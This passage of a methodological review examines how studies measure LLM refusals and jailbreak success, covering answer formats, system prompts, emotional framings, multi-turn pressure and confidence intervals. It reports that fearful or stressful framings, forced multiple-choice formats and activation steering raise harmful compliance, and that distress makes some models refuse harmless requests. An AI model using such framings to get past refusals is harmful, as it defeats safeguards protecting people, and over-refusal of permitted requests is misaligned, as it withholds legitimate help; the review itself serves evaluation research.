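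To compare the factors, they calculated an index of how far the distribution of refusals shifts, on average, once the value of a single factor is known. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt. The index runs from 0 to 1, but its values are not shares of the total variation, so they need not add up to 100%. It treats phrasing and format as one factor.

Their regression has a coefficient for each of the nine prompts, so we can separate the effects of wording and format. The next table converts these coefficients into refusal rates for a case where the first phrasing with a free answer leads to a refusal 50% of the time.

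| Answer format | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 50% | 16% | 39% |
| Label only | 19% | 13% | 12% |
| Must pick an option | 18% | 13% | 13% |

These differences are large, even though the prompt may rank last among the four factors. When the model can answer freely, switching from the first phrasing to the second lowers refusals about as much as requiring a label does. The phrasing matters much less once the model has to give a label.

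Some of this may come from how the researchers counted refusals. They counted any answer that opened with "No," as a refusal. The first and third phrasings ask whether a certain person *would* classify the text in a certain way, so "No, they wouldn't" could be a genuine answer. The second is worded more like a statement and invites that reply less.

The effect of format also varied between models. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the time when it could answer freely and 13.2% on average over the three formats, so nearly all its refusals came from the free format. The two Llama 2 models, by contrast, refused less often when they could answer freely (61% and 74%) than on average (77% and 87%). A tester who used only one format could therefore rank some models incorrectly.

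A restrictive format can greatly increase measured compliance with harmful requests. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented 300 harmful questions to 14 models, both as open questions and as multiple-choice questions without a harmless option. In Chinese, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 1.0% for open questions to 31.0% in a multiple-choice format, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0.0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 reached only 1.7%. Adding an explicit option to refuse brought the rate close to zero for several of the stronger models.

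These figures don't isolate the effect of format, because the options contain harmful suggestions and the model only has to endorse one. Chen and colleagues partly address this with a stricter count, limited to answers that add usable detail. Averaged over all the models, that rate was still only about 5% for open questions in either language, but it reached 53.4% in Chinese and 51.7% in English with multiple choice. But the multiple-choice format that produced these peaks also asked for an explanation, which gave models a reason to add detail.

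Structured output may have milder effects. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on hard maths problems fell by 9 points when the software required output in JSON, a common data format, but the drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 26 points when a long instruction described the required structure, so the burden of the instructions may matter more than the format itself. Accuracy is different from refusal, but *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) gives a reason to test both. It found that an internal signal associated with refusal in AI agents distinguished harmful from harmless requests less clearly when descriptions of the agents' available tools were in a structured format than when the same content was in plain text.

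### System prompts, chat templates and spacing

Most chatbots also receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models with eight families of system prompts, each at three levels of clarity. The system prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused requests overall. They had smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models told safe requests from unsafe ones. Clearer instructions led to more refusals but did not reliably improve that ability.

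*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that take images as well as text. Safety instructions gave limited and inconsistent gains on harmful requests, while refusals of harmless ones rose, reaching 43.7% for one model on one set of questions. A lower attack success rate under a new system prompt may therefore mean only that the model refuses more requests of all kinds, and testers need to include harmless requests to check for this.

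System prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Klerings and colleagues used the recommended system prompt for three model families and none for the others. Tulu 3 70B had the smallest gap between grammatical forms, but its prompt calls it "helpful and harmless", which may have contributed to that result. Results also depend on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording them moved the measured rate of harmful answers for DeepSeek V3 from 13.3% to 37.5%.

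Before a conversation reaches the model, software wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. The format, called a chat template, differs between model families. Klerings and colleagues used each model's own template, which is sensible for measuring normal behaviour but doesn't show how much a faulty or outdated template would change the refusal rate. People who run open models themselves can easily use such a template by mistake, while users of commercial chatbots normally have no control over the template.

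Even blank lines can have a large effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied a base version of Olmo, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. It gave a harmful response to unsafe requests 42.4% of the time when its answer began with "Okay", but 0.2% of the time when two line breaks came before that word. Models trained to refuse may react much less, and the researchers controlled the start of the answer, which most users can't do. Still, a tester who adds a tearful paragraph and a blank line before a request changes the spacing as well as the emotion, and should give the plain version the same layout.

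## Emotional framings and the choice of template

Adding a tearful paragraph to a prompt changes more than altering its spacing does. The paragraph makes the prompt longer, introduces a person with a problem, often adds a "please" and may give the model a reason to help. Many tests of emotional pressure compare a prompt containing such a paragraph with a bare request, so the difference they measure includes the effects of all these changes as well as the emotion.

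### Separating the emotion from the sentence

Suppose a model insults the user 28% of the time after "Call me a jerk" and 40% of the time after "I've had a dreadful week. Please call me a jerk." The extra 12 points could come from the distress, the "please", the added sentence or the mention of the user's life. A control of the same form helps to separate the effect of the distress from the others. If the model insults the user 35% of the time after "I've had an ordinary week. Please call me a jerk", then seven of the 12 points come from the form and five from replacing "ordinary" with "dreadful".

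Those five points apply to only one pair of sentences. "I'm exhausted" against "I'm well rested" might give a difference of two points, or of minus three. More answers to the original pair wouldn't reveal this, so a tester needs several matched pairs. The average difference estimates the effect of distress, and the spread between pairs measures how much the result depends on the wording.

Some emotional templates also contain instructions. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave small language models programming tasks with a constraint they couldn't honestly satisfy in general, then sent a follow-up message in one of eight tones, with one message per tone. The calm message asks for the most truthful answer, while the "pressure" message says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes the shortcut after the pressure message may be following the instruction rather than reacting to the tone.

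Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, used a better control. They studied whether models encourage users to make risky decisions, such as quitting a job to write full time with about 500 followers and six months of savings. Users gave the same facts in a single message, over several messages without emotion, or over the same number of messages expressing burnout, loneliness or desperation. The study tested six commercial models at a temperature of 1.0, with six conversations for each combination of model, scenario and condition (324 in total). Another model scored the tested models' encouragement from 0 to 100.

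The average score was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the unemotional conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. Measured against the unemotional conversation, which is the matched control, the emotional effect is 12.9 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 19.7). Measured against the single message, it would have been 19.3 points. The extra 6.4 points come from spreading the facts over several messages, although that difference was not statistically significant. A second judge scored both conversations higher, but the emotional effect was nearly the same, at 13.9 points.

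The interval treats the 216 unemotional and distressed conversations as independent, but they came from only three scenarios, each with its own distressed text. Distress raised the average score in all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight if distress had no effect. Some of the emotional lines also carry information. A user who can't imagine holding on without writing has a stronger reason to write than one who enjoys it, so the model isn't responding only to tone.

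Shin and colleagues also found a fault that could affect any test of compliance. In their first round of data, GPT-5.5 returned empty answers and many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers broke off after a few words. These answers contained little encouragement, so the two models looked resistant to emotion. After they fixed the settings and collected the answers again, both models showed significant effects, of 13.2 and 22.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only one of the six models without a significant change, at −3.1 points.

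Speech lets testers vary emotion without changing the words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) used spoken harmful requests with the same content and speaker characteristics but different vocal emotions. Safety differed substantially between emotions, and moderate intensity was often riskier than strong. This is good evidence that emotion can matter apart from wording, at least for models that take audio. It also suggests that testers can't assume a more desperate template will have a larger effect.

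### Eleven styles against one plain request

Panda and Rai did not include a neutral control that matched the form of their styled prompts. They tested each of eleven styles with one template and a set of GPT-4.1 rewrites, and ran each prompt once per model. They report that the styles raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points. The largest increase was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, whose rate on the HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% with the plain wording to 64.5% with the rewrites.

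Each template combines its emotion with other features. The fearful one, for instance, also includes a plea not to be judged and a statement of confidence that the model can answer. It introduces every request as a question, even when the request is phrased as a command, and Klerings and colleagues found that grammatical form alone can change success rates by tens of points. The rewrites also change more than the emotion. In the paper's example, the fearful rewrite replaces the user with a hypothetical "someone", which makes the request more like the conditional sentences that succeeded most often in Klerings and colleagues' test.

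The larger problem appears when we compare the paper's tables. One gives each model's success rate for plain requests, for templates and for rewrites. Another gives the rate for each style, averaged over the models. The next table averages the first over the sixteen models and the second over the eleven styles. (MultiJail and JailbreakHub are the other two collections from which the requests came.)

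| Requests | Plain | Templates | Rewrites | Average single style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 7.4% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 19.8% | 28.8% | 4.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 45.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |

The template and rewrite columns cannot be ordinary averages over the styles. If they were, the single-style average would lie between them, but it is far below both on all three collections, and even below the rate for plain requests.

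The two columns most likely count a request as a success if any of the eleven styles worked. The HarmBench sample had 200 requests, so with one verdict per request, the rates can only change in steps of 0.5 percentage points. All 32 HarmBench rates for templates and rewrites fit this pattern, ending in 0 or 5 when given to one decimal place. If the rates were averages over all 2,200 answers per model and method, only about a fifth would do so. The rates are therefore almost certainly based on one verdict per request rather than one per answer.

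Other ways of reaching one verdict per request don't fit the table. If each request had been tested in one style, the columns would again be close to the single-style average. If a request had to succeed in most of the styles, the average single-style rate on HarmBench would have to be at least 15%, twice the rate in the table. The paper's discussion also attributes the largest gains to "at least one linguistic style" getting past a refusal.

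On this reading, the headline gains compare eleven tries at a styled request with one try at the plain request, which makes style look more effective than it is. Zhou and colleagues' test gives some idea of the size of this inflation. Averaged over their five models, harmful help rose from 12.4% with the original wording to 20.5% when success on any of five forms counted, none of them emotional. The rise for Panda and Rai's templates, from 10.4% to 19.8%, is only slightly larger, despite more than twice as many wordings. The models and requests differ, so this doesn't show that the templates' emotion had no effect. The rewrites' 36.1% is harder to explain by the number of tries alone.

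The single-style rates suggest much smaller effects. On HarmBench, the fearful style succeeded 13.2% of the time and the pleading style 4.7%, compared with 10.4% for plain requests. The small net increase for the fearful style combines larger changes in opposite directions. According to the same table, 9.7% of requests succeeded with the fearful style but not in plain wording. The other 3.5% succeeded in both, so about 6.9% must have succeeded only in plain wording.

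However, the JailbreakHub figures cast doubt on the single-style table. Every style, including the polite one, had a success rate between 9.7% and 12.8%, compared with 32.1% for plain requests. Either all eleven styles cut the success rate by at least 60%, or the rates in the single-style table were calculated with a larger denominator than those in the other table. The estimate for fear depends on the single-style table, but the step-size argument does not.

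With the labels for each request, style, method and model, anyone could calculate both the one-attempt success rate for each style and the share of requests that succeeded in any style. A fair test of the second figure would also need eleven unemotional wordings of each request, because repeating the plain wording at temperature 0 would mostly produce the same answer.

Panda and Rai offer another argument that style itself causes the successes. They had GPT-4.1 restate the styled requests neutrally, and the average success rate on HarmBench fell from 36.1% to 11.0%. If GPT-4.1 restated each request only once, this again compares eleven tries with one. On JailbreakHub, the rate fell to 5.7%, far below the 32.1% for the plain requests, so the restatement must have removed more than emotional style. It may have softened the requests or cut other text that helped them succeed.

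The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed well with human labels on 400 answers. It missed unethical answers 6.0% of the time and wrongly flagged answers 1.5% of the time. But these were answers to the original HarmBench requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judge makes different mistakes on the warmer or more apologetic answers that emotional requests may receive.

### Distressed openings with calm counterparts

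*EmoRSS* comes closer to isolating emotion. It wrote first-person openings in calm and distressed versions and placed them before 512 requests, half of them harmful. One calm opening describes a stomach that feels at ease, and its distressed counterpart describes one knotted with anxiety. The 48 pairs of openings came in six families of eight. One family showed distress through physical symptoms, and another used terse, agitated sentences. Two pairs from each family appeared only in the validation half of the requests, which reduced the risk that the results would depend on familiar phrases.

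A human and GPT-4o also rated 64 complete pairs of prompts. They scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale, gave both versions the same median naturalness score, and found no change in what the user was asking for. These ratings are much stronger evidence that the emotional manipulation worked than a template's label is.

On the harmless validation requests, distressed openings raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 17.19% to 21.35% and Qwen3 8B's from 6.25% to 22.91%. The Llama change involves very few requests. Of the 128 harmless requests, 64 came from one source and 32 from each of two others. With distressed openings, Llama refused 9 of the 64 and 11 and 5 from the two smaller sources, a total of 25, or 19.5%. The reported 21.35% is the average of the three sources' rates, which gives each request from the smaller sources twice the weight of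 one from the largest.

The 17.19% for calm openings could be a similar average, or it could be 22 refusals out of 128. If it is an average, distress added between four and eight refusals, provided that no source had fewer refusals under distress. If it is 22 out of 128, distress added three refusals.

The paper seems to mix the two kinds of average elsewhere. It reports that a random change to the models' internal states lowered refusals of distressed requests by 1.82 points on both models, to 19.53% and 21.09%. Those figures correspond to 25 and 27 refusals out of 128 requests. The models refused the same numbers of requests without the change, so the reported drop probably comes from the averaging.

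To check that certain internal directions control refusal, the researchers also pushed the models' internal states in random directions while the models answered the calm requests. These random controls give a rough idea of how easily the refusal rate moves. On Llama, two of the four random pushes lowered the rate by 5.73 points, more than the 4.17-point rise from distress. A random push inside a model isn't equivalent to rewording a prompt, but the comparison shows that a change of this size can occur without any emotional cause. The effect of distress is much more convincing on Qwen, where distress raised the refusal rate by 16.66 points and the random pushes moved it by at most 3.13.

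Its exact size still depends on what counts as a refusal. The refusal rate for Qwen was based on 27 refusals in response to 128 distressed requests. When the researchers annotated the same responses in more detail, they found only 18 without a substantive answer. At least nine responses must therefore have been counted as refusals in one analysis and as substantive answers in the other.

We can learn little from the harmful requests, because the models almost never complied. Llama complied with none of the 128 in either version, while Qwen complied with two or three after calm openings and one after distressed openings. A model with a 1% chance of complying with each request would comply with none of them in 28% of such tests. *EmoRSS* therefore provides no evidence that distress raises harmful compliance, but it could easily have missed an increase of one or two percentage points.

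### Stressful stories in the system prompt

A larger test, *FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), did find an increase. It placed the emotional text in the system prompt and left the user's harmful request unchanged. The test used five stressful stories, such as a combat ambush, a hurricane and a home invasion, and six relaxing texts about settings such as a beach or an autumn walk. It also used two neutral texts of similar length, one about a two-chamber legislature and one giving instructions for a vacuum cleaner. Each of ten models answered 520 AdvBench requests once with each text, at a temperature of 0.7. The judge saw the request and the answer but not the added text, so that text could affect the verdict only by changing the answer.

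| System prompt | Answers | Judged harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

The 95% confidence intervals were 1.35–1.83% for the neutral texts and 2.42–2.81% for the stressful ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the difference as a 65.2% increase, which is about one percentage point. Compared with no system prompt, the increase would be 44%. The relaxing texts are a useful second control because they also describe scenes and sensations, but their rate was almost the same as that of the neutral texts.

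Like Shin and colleagues' test, these intervals treat every answer as separate evidence. But the 26,000 answers share five stories, so a quirk in one story could have affected 5,200 of them. The paper also gives a rate for each text on the five open models. The five stressful stories ranged from 3.23% to 4.19%, and the eight other texts ranged from 1.96% to 2.73%. If stress made no difference, the stressful stories would have the five highest rates by chance only once in 1,287 times. This calculation counts each text as one piece of evidence and still supports a real difference between the groups. With only the two neutral texts for comparison, the chance would be one in 21.

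The per-text rates also show how much the result of a study with one template could vary. Comparing the military story with the vacuum instructions gives an increase of 0.7 points, while comparing the ambush with the legislature gives 1.8. A study could fairly report either figure as "the effect of stress" on the same models and requests.

But all the stories are also about physical danger, and several involve violence. A model may become more willing to discuss harm after reading about an ambush, whether or not the story is stressful. To separate the effects of stress and danger, a tester could add stressful stories without physical danger, such as one about a failed exam, and calm texts about dangerous subjects, such as a museum's description of old weapons.

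Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that the models' measured psychological state predicts attack success. They gave the five open models questionnaires for anxiety, depression and stress, using the probabilities the models assigned to different answers. Across 22 versions of the texts, some of them longer, scores on a stress scale correlated with success rates at 0.75. Among the ten versions of the stressful stories, however, the correlation was only about −0.08. The scores therefore separate stressful stories from the rest but don't predict which stressful stories work best, and they could just as well reflect the stories' subject matter.

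The effect was statistically significant on five of the ten models. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the safety training of some others, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, may partly resist emotional manipulation, but the intervals are too wide to support this suggestion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the odds of a harmful answer were 2.21 times as high under stress, with an interval of 0.49 to 9.96. The model gave so few harmful answers that the data are compatible with either no effect or a larger effect than on any other model.

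### Opposite results on the same model

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that negative emotion makes models refuse more. They placed a sentence of bad news before requests, such as that a friend is sick or a career is ruined. Of the 15 sentences they used, the one with the strongest effect on the model's internal state raised refusals by 30%. Their requests included harmless ones that sound risky, so some of this increase may be the same excessive caution that *EmoRSS* found.

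They also identified one direction in the model's internal state for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and another for arousal (how intense it is), and pushed the model along each. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B towards higher arousal lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 86.5% to 59.5%, while pushing it towards lower arousal raised the rate. Stronger pushes lowered the rate to about 5%, but arousal pushes of that strength also made 29–71% of the outputs abnormal. Pushing it in nine random directions changed the rate by no more than 2–3 points.

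Sun and colleagues base their explanation on the first words of the answer. Typical refusal words such as "can't" are associated with low arousal and unpleasantness, and compliance words such as "Here" with more positive and intense emotion. Pushing the model towards higher arousal therefore raises the scores of the compliance words. This could explain why a sad sentence and a frightening story have opposite effects. But adding the individual direction for fear, anger, sadness or joy raised refusals, even though fear and anger are intense emotions. The experiments used greedy decoding and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the refusal rates, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

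The next table compares the results of four studies on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Study | Emotional text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and Rai | Eleven styles in the user's message | One plain wording | HarmBench compliance rose from 2.5% to 10.5% with templates and 19.5% with rewrites |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Five stressful stories in the system prompt | Two neutral texts | AdvBench compliance rose from 6.4% to 8.7% |
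| *EmoRSS* | Distressed openings in the user's message | Calm openings of the same form | No harmful compliance in either version; refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Fifteen pieces of bad news before the request | No added sentence | Refusals rose by up to 30% |

Differences between models can't explain these disagreements. The texts differ in whose emotion they describe. In *EmoRSS* the user is distressed, while Sun and colleagues' sentences tell the model that something bad has happened to "you". The controls and counting rules differ too. The results of *EmoRSS* and of the test by Kuznetsov and colleagues also conflict less than they seem to, because the increases the latter found on Llama and Qwen3 8B, 2.3 and 2.5 points, would add only about three compliant answers in a set of 128 requests.

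Studies also disagree about which emotions work best. On HarmBench, Panda and Rai's curious, fearful and compassionate styles had the highest single-style rates, while the angry, scolding and threatening styles had some of the lowest. In *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* (2025), which tested reasoning models that take images as well as text, a confrontational persona always had the highest success rate. Anger may affect the two kinds of model differently. But Panda and Rai used one angry template and a set of rewrites from a single model, so their ranking may partly reflect wording rather than emotion.

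Some emotional texts increase harmful compliance on some models, but distress can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the evidence does not support the general claim that emotion weakens refusals. It remains uncertain how much a new fearful sentence would change either rate, even for a model that several groups have tested.

### When the pressure lasts for several turns

People under pressure often keep pleading after a refusal. A tester can imitate this with a fixed script. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, the user pushed the model towards an answer three times with prewritten messages, whatever the model replied. Some scripts changed the emotion along the way, from joy to despair or from anxiety to relief. The main result came from the model's reply to the last push. A fixed script gives every model the same user messages, but the conversation may sound odd when the user ignores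 the model's last reply.

Another language model can play the user and respond to each reply. This makes the conversation more natural but adds a source of randomness, because the software samples the user's messages as well as the answers. A small difference early on can change the rest of the conversation. For example, the simulated user may become more desperate after a sympathetic refusal but angry after a curt one. Two models that start with the same request will soon be answering different messages, so a tester can still match them by scenario but not by prompt.

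The choice of simulated user also affects success rates. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had the same GPT-4o agent handle 115 customer service tasks with four models playing the customer. The agent's average success rate over three runs was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviations between runs were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the gap is probably more than chance, although three runs estimate the spread only roughly. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) ran ten conversations per task and found that assistants performed worse with a simulated user whose messages varied more.

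Simulated customers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions, which is a particular concern for a test of emotional pressure. Seshadri and colleagues had real users in the United States try tasks on which the agent had failed in all five runs with simulated users, and 30.8% of these attempts succeeded. Some successes were to be expected because the tasks were chosen for their five failures, and the agent would sometimes succeed on a sixth run even with the same simulated user.

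In such tests, the conversation is the unit to count. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations with five replies each. In ten of them, the model gives way at the second reply and keeps complying, so 40 of the 500 replies are compliant. Because one more such conversation would add four compliant replies at once, the 500 replies contain far less information than 500 separate tries would. The tester can report that the model gave way in 10% of conversations and base the uncertainty on 100 conversations, or on fewer independent units if several conversations share a request.

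A per-conversation success rate also depends on the conversation's length, since every extra turn gives the model another chance to comply, much like another try in an any-of-*k* test. The neutral control therefore needs as many turns as the emotional version. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of users who press AI agents to change their answers, included a control in which the user repeated a neutral request over three turns, the same number as in its escalating-pressure condition. But another condition, in which the user kept repeating a statement, lasted up to five turns, giving the model up to two more chances to give way.

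The conversations with escalating pressure ended as soon as the model conceded, refused or moved to a third answer. The study used seeds to choose the user's statements, so the two kinds of agent it compared received the same statement under the same condition. This removes one source of difference between the agents while still letting the tester use more than one statement.

Repeating a conversation shows how much of the result is due to chance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 as a persistent user that changed tactics when a model deflected, with one conversation of up to six turns for each scenario and model. This design covers many scenarios with few conversations and can give a reasonable average over them. But if one model gives way in a particular scenario and another doesn't, a single conversation with each isn't enough to tell whether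 the models differ or the simulated user happened to plead better with one of them.

A tester can measure these sources of variation separately. Sampling several replies to the same saved conversation shows how much the model's next answer varies. Restarting the whole conversation with the same request and simulated user adds the variation in the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. Changing the emotional instructions given to the simulated user shows how much the results depend on the framing, as long as the tester tries several sets of instructions for each emotion.

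## The uncertainty of a single success rate

In the earlier hypothetical test, model A complied with 10 of 100 emotionally framed requests. Another 100 requests would probably give a different number, even with a perfect judge. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

### Ten successes in a hundred

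In the simplest case, the tester draws the requests independently from a large pool, words each one separately and collects one answer to each. The standard error is then √[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*], where *m* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of requests. For model A, this is 3 percentage points. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, which gives 4.1% to 15.9%. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that many AI companies draw error bars of only one standard error. Such bars capture the true value only about 68% of the time.

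The usual interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats the measured rate as if it followed a bell curve around the true one. It also calculates the standard error from the measured rate, which may be wrong. The Wilson interval avoids the second problem by testing each possible true rate with that rate's own standard error. If the true rate were 5.5%, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and a result of 10% would be just within 1.96 standard errors. The same is true at 17.4%, where the standard error is 3.8 points. The Wilson interval for 10 successes in 100 is therefore 5.5% to 17.4%. In general, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

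[*m* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For model B, which complied with 5 of 100 requests, the interval is 2.2% to 11.2%. The two intervals overlap, but determining whether the models differ requires a separate test.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often the various intervals contain the true rate. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. The paper drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely.

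Attack success rates are often close to zero, where the approximation is less accurate than in this average over all rates. Suppose a model complies with 2% of requests. A test of 100 requests will have no successes 13% of the time, and the usual interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. If there are two successes, the interval extends below zero, to −0.7%. The usual interval contains 2% in only about 87% of tests, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval.

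Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact method, because it is wider than necessary. The Bayesian calculation treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test and then updates on the results. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *c* and 1 + *n* − *c*. This gives Model A an interval of about 5.6% to 17.5%, almost the same as Wilson's. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates were near 0 or 100%.

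### No successes at all

A model that refuses all 100 requests may still comply with some others. The one-sided 95% upper limit on its compliance rate is the rate *α* at which 100 refusals in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *α*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives 2.95%, or about 3%. For *n* refusals in a row, 3/*n* is a good approximation, so a tester would need about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. The Wilson interval for 0 in 100 extends to 3.7%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

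Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 unaltered requests once each and saw no successes, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 5.8%. When they later collected 100 answers per request, half of the requests succeeded at least once, which implies a success rate of at least about 0.5% per attempt. The first test had too few answers to detect such a rate reliably.

The 3% limit requires 100 separate requests. If a tester instead makes ten requests ten times each, and each request always has the same outcome, the test has only ten independent results. With no successes, the upper limit is then 26%. Similarly, when a model always complies, the results give a lower limit on its true compliance rate. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that at least six unanimous votes are needed to show, at the 95% level, that a majority of all possible votes would agree. Five unanimous votes are still compatible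 with a true share of 48%.

### Requests as a sample from a larger population

These intervals assume that the requests are a sample from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit for language model tests. It treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, unlimited population of similar questions, and the goal is to estimate the model's average score over that population.

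It can be hard to say what population a set of harmful requests represents, since testers rarely draw them at random. The MLCommons researchers picked requests that several models had already answered unsafely. An interval for their test applies to other requests that would have passed the same selection, and these may be very different from what users ask.

Miller's next concern is questions that come in related groups, or clusters. The standard error for independent questions is then usually too small, because a model that gets one question in a cluster right is more likely to get the others right too. The clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of answers in the same cluster:

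√[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *m*)(*s*ⱼ − *m*)].

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of answers, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the two scores, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If answers in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average *m*, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Clustered standard errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model on this test, 3.05 times the ordinary 0.44. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

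A test that sends each request in several emotional styles has the same structure as MGSM. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests in eleven styles each, and the model complies in 10% of the 1,100 answers. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the correlation between two answers to the same request is 0.5, the clustered standard error is 2.2 points. If all eleven answers to each request agree, it is 3.0 points, the same as for 100 independent answers.

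Repeated runs of a request also form a cluster. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis et al., 2026) calculates its Wilson intervals as if 1,000 prompts with five seeds each were 5,000 independent results. At a success rate of 50%, this gives a margin of ±1.4 percentage points. If the five runs of each prompt always agreed, the correct margin would be ±3.1 points.

### Repeated answers and temperature

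Repeated answers can still make a test more precise. Miller recommends averaging the *K* answers to each question first and then calculating the standard error from these averages. With *x* for a question's long-run average score, the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) is

[variance of *x* between questions + (average variance between answers to the same question)/*K*] / *n*.

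Repeating each question reduces only the variance between answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. Even unlimited answers can reduce it by only two-thirds.

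Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between answers, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In the same example, suppose each question has two possible one-token answers. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance of doing so was above 50%, and otherwise never does. This removes the variance between answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A test with one answer per question is no more precise than before, and a test with many answers per question is less precise because repeats can't reduce the variance between questions.

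Lowering the temperature can also bias the result. If the chances are spread between 1/3 and 1, the average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0.

### What later work changed

Bowyer and colleagues showed that Miller's clustered standard errors also fail in small tests. In their simulations with few questions, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters captured it often enough at every size they tried. Miller's formula is therefore more reliable with hundreds of clusters than with ten.

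*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes two quantities that a single score might represent. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Miller's standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the test questions are fixed. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

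*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provided the measurements that Miller's framework lacked. It separated variation between answers from variation between questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models. For differences between two models, variation between answers was usually larger at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, so repeats can often help considerably. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, variation between answers dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same, which supports Miller's advice on temperature. All of Wang's tests scored correct answers, so the balance may differ for refusals.

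Wang also found a flaw in how testers measure run-to-run variation. They often run the whole test a few times and calculate the spread of the overall scores. With five runs, this estimate uses only five numbers. Testers can instead calculate the variance among the five answers to each question, average it over the questions and divide by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 questions, the variance of the estimate from overall scores was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate.

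Neither Miller's formula nor Wang's measurements include a separate term for the wording of a prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) added terms for wordings, judges and temperatures. If a test uses one wording and one judge, adding questions narrows the interval around the result for that combination. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, ordinary 95% intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they covered the average over several judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

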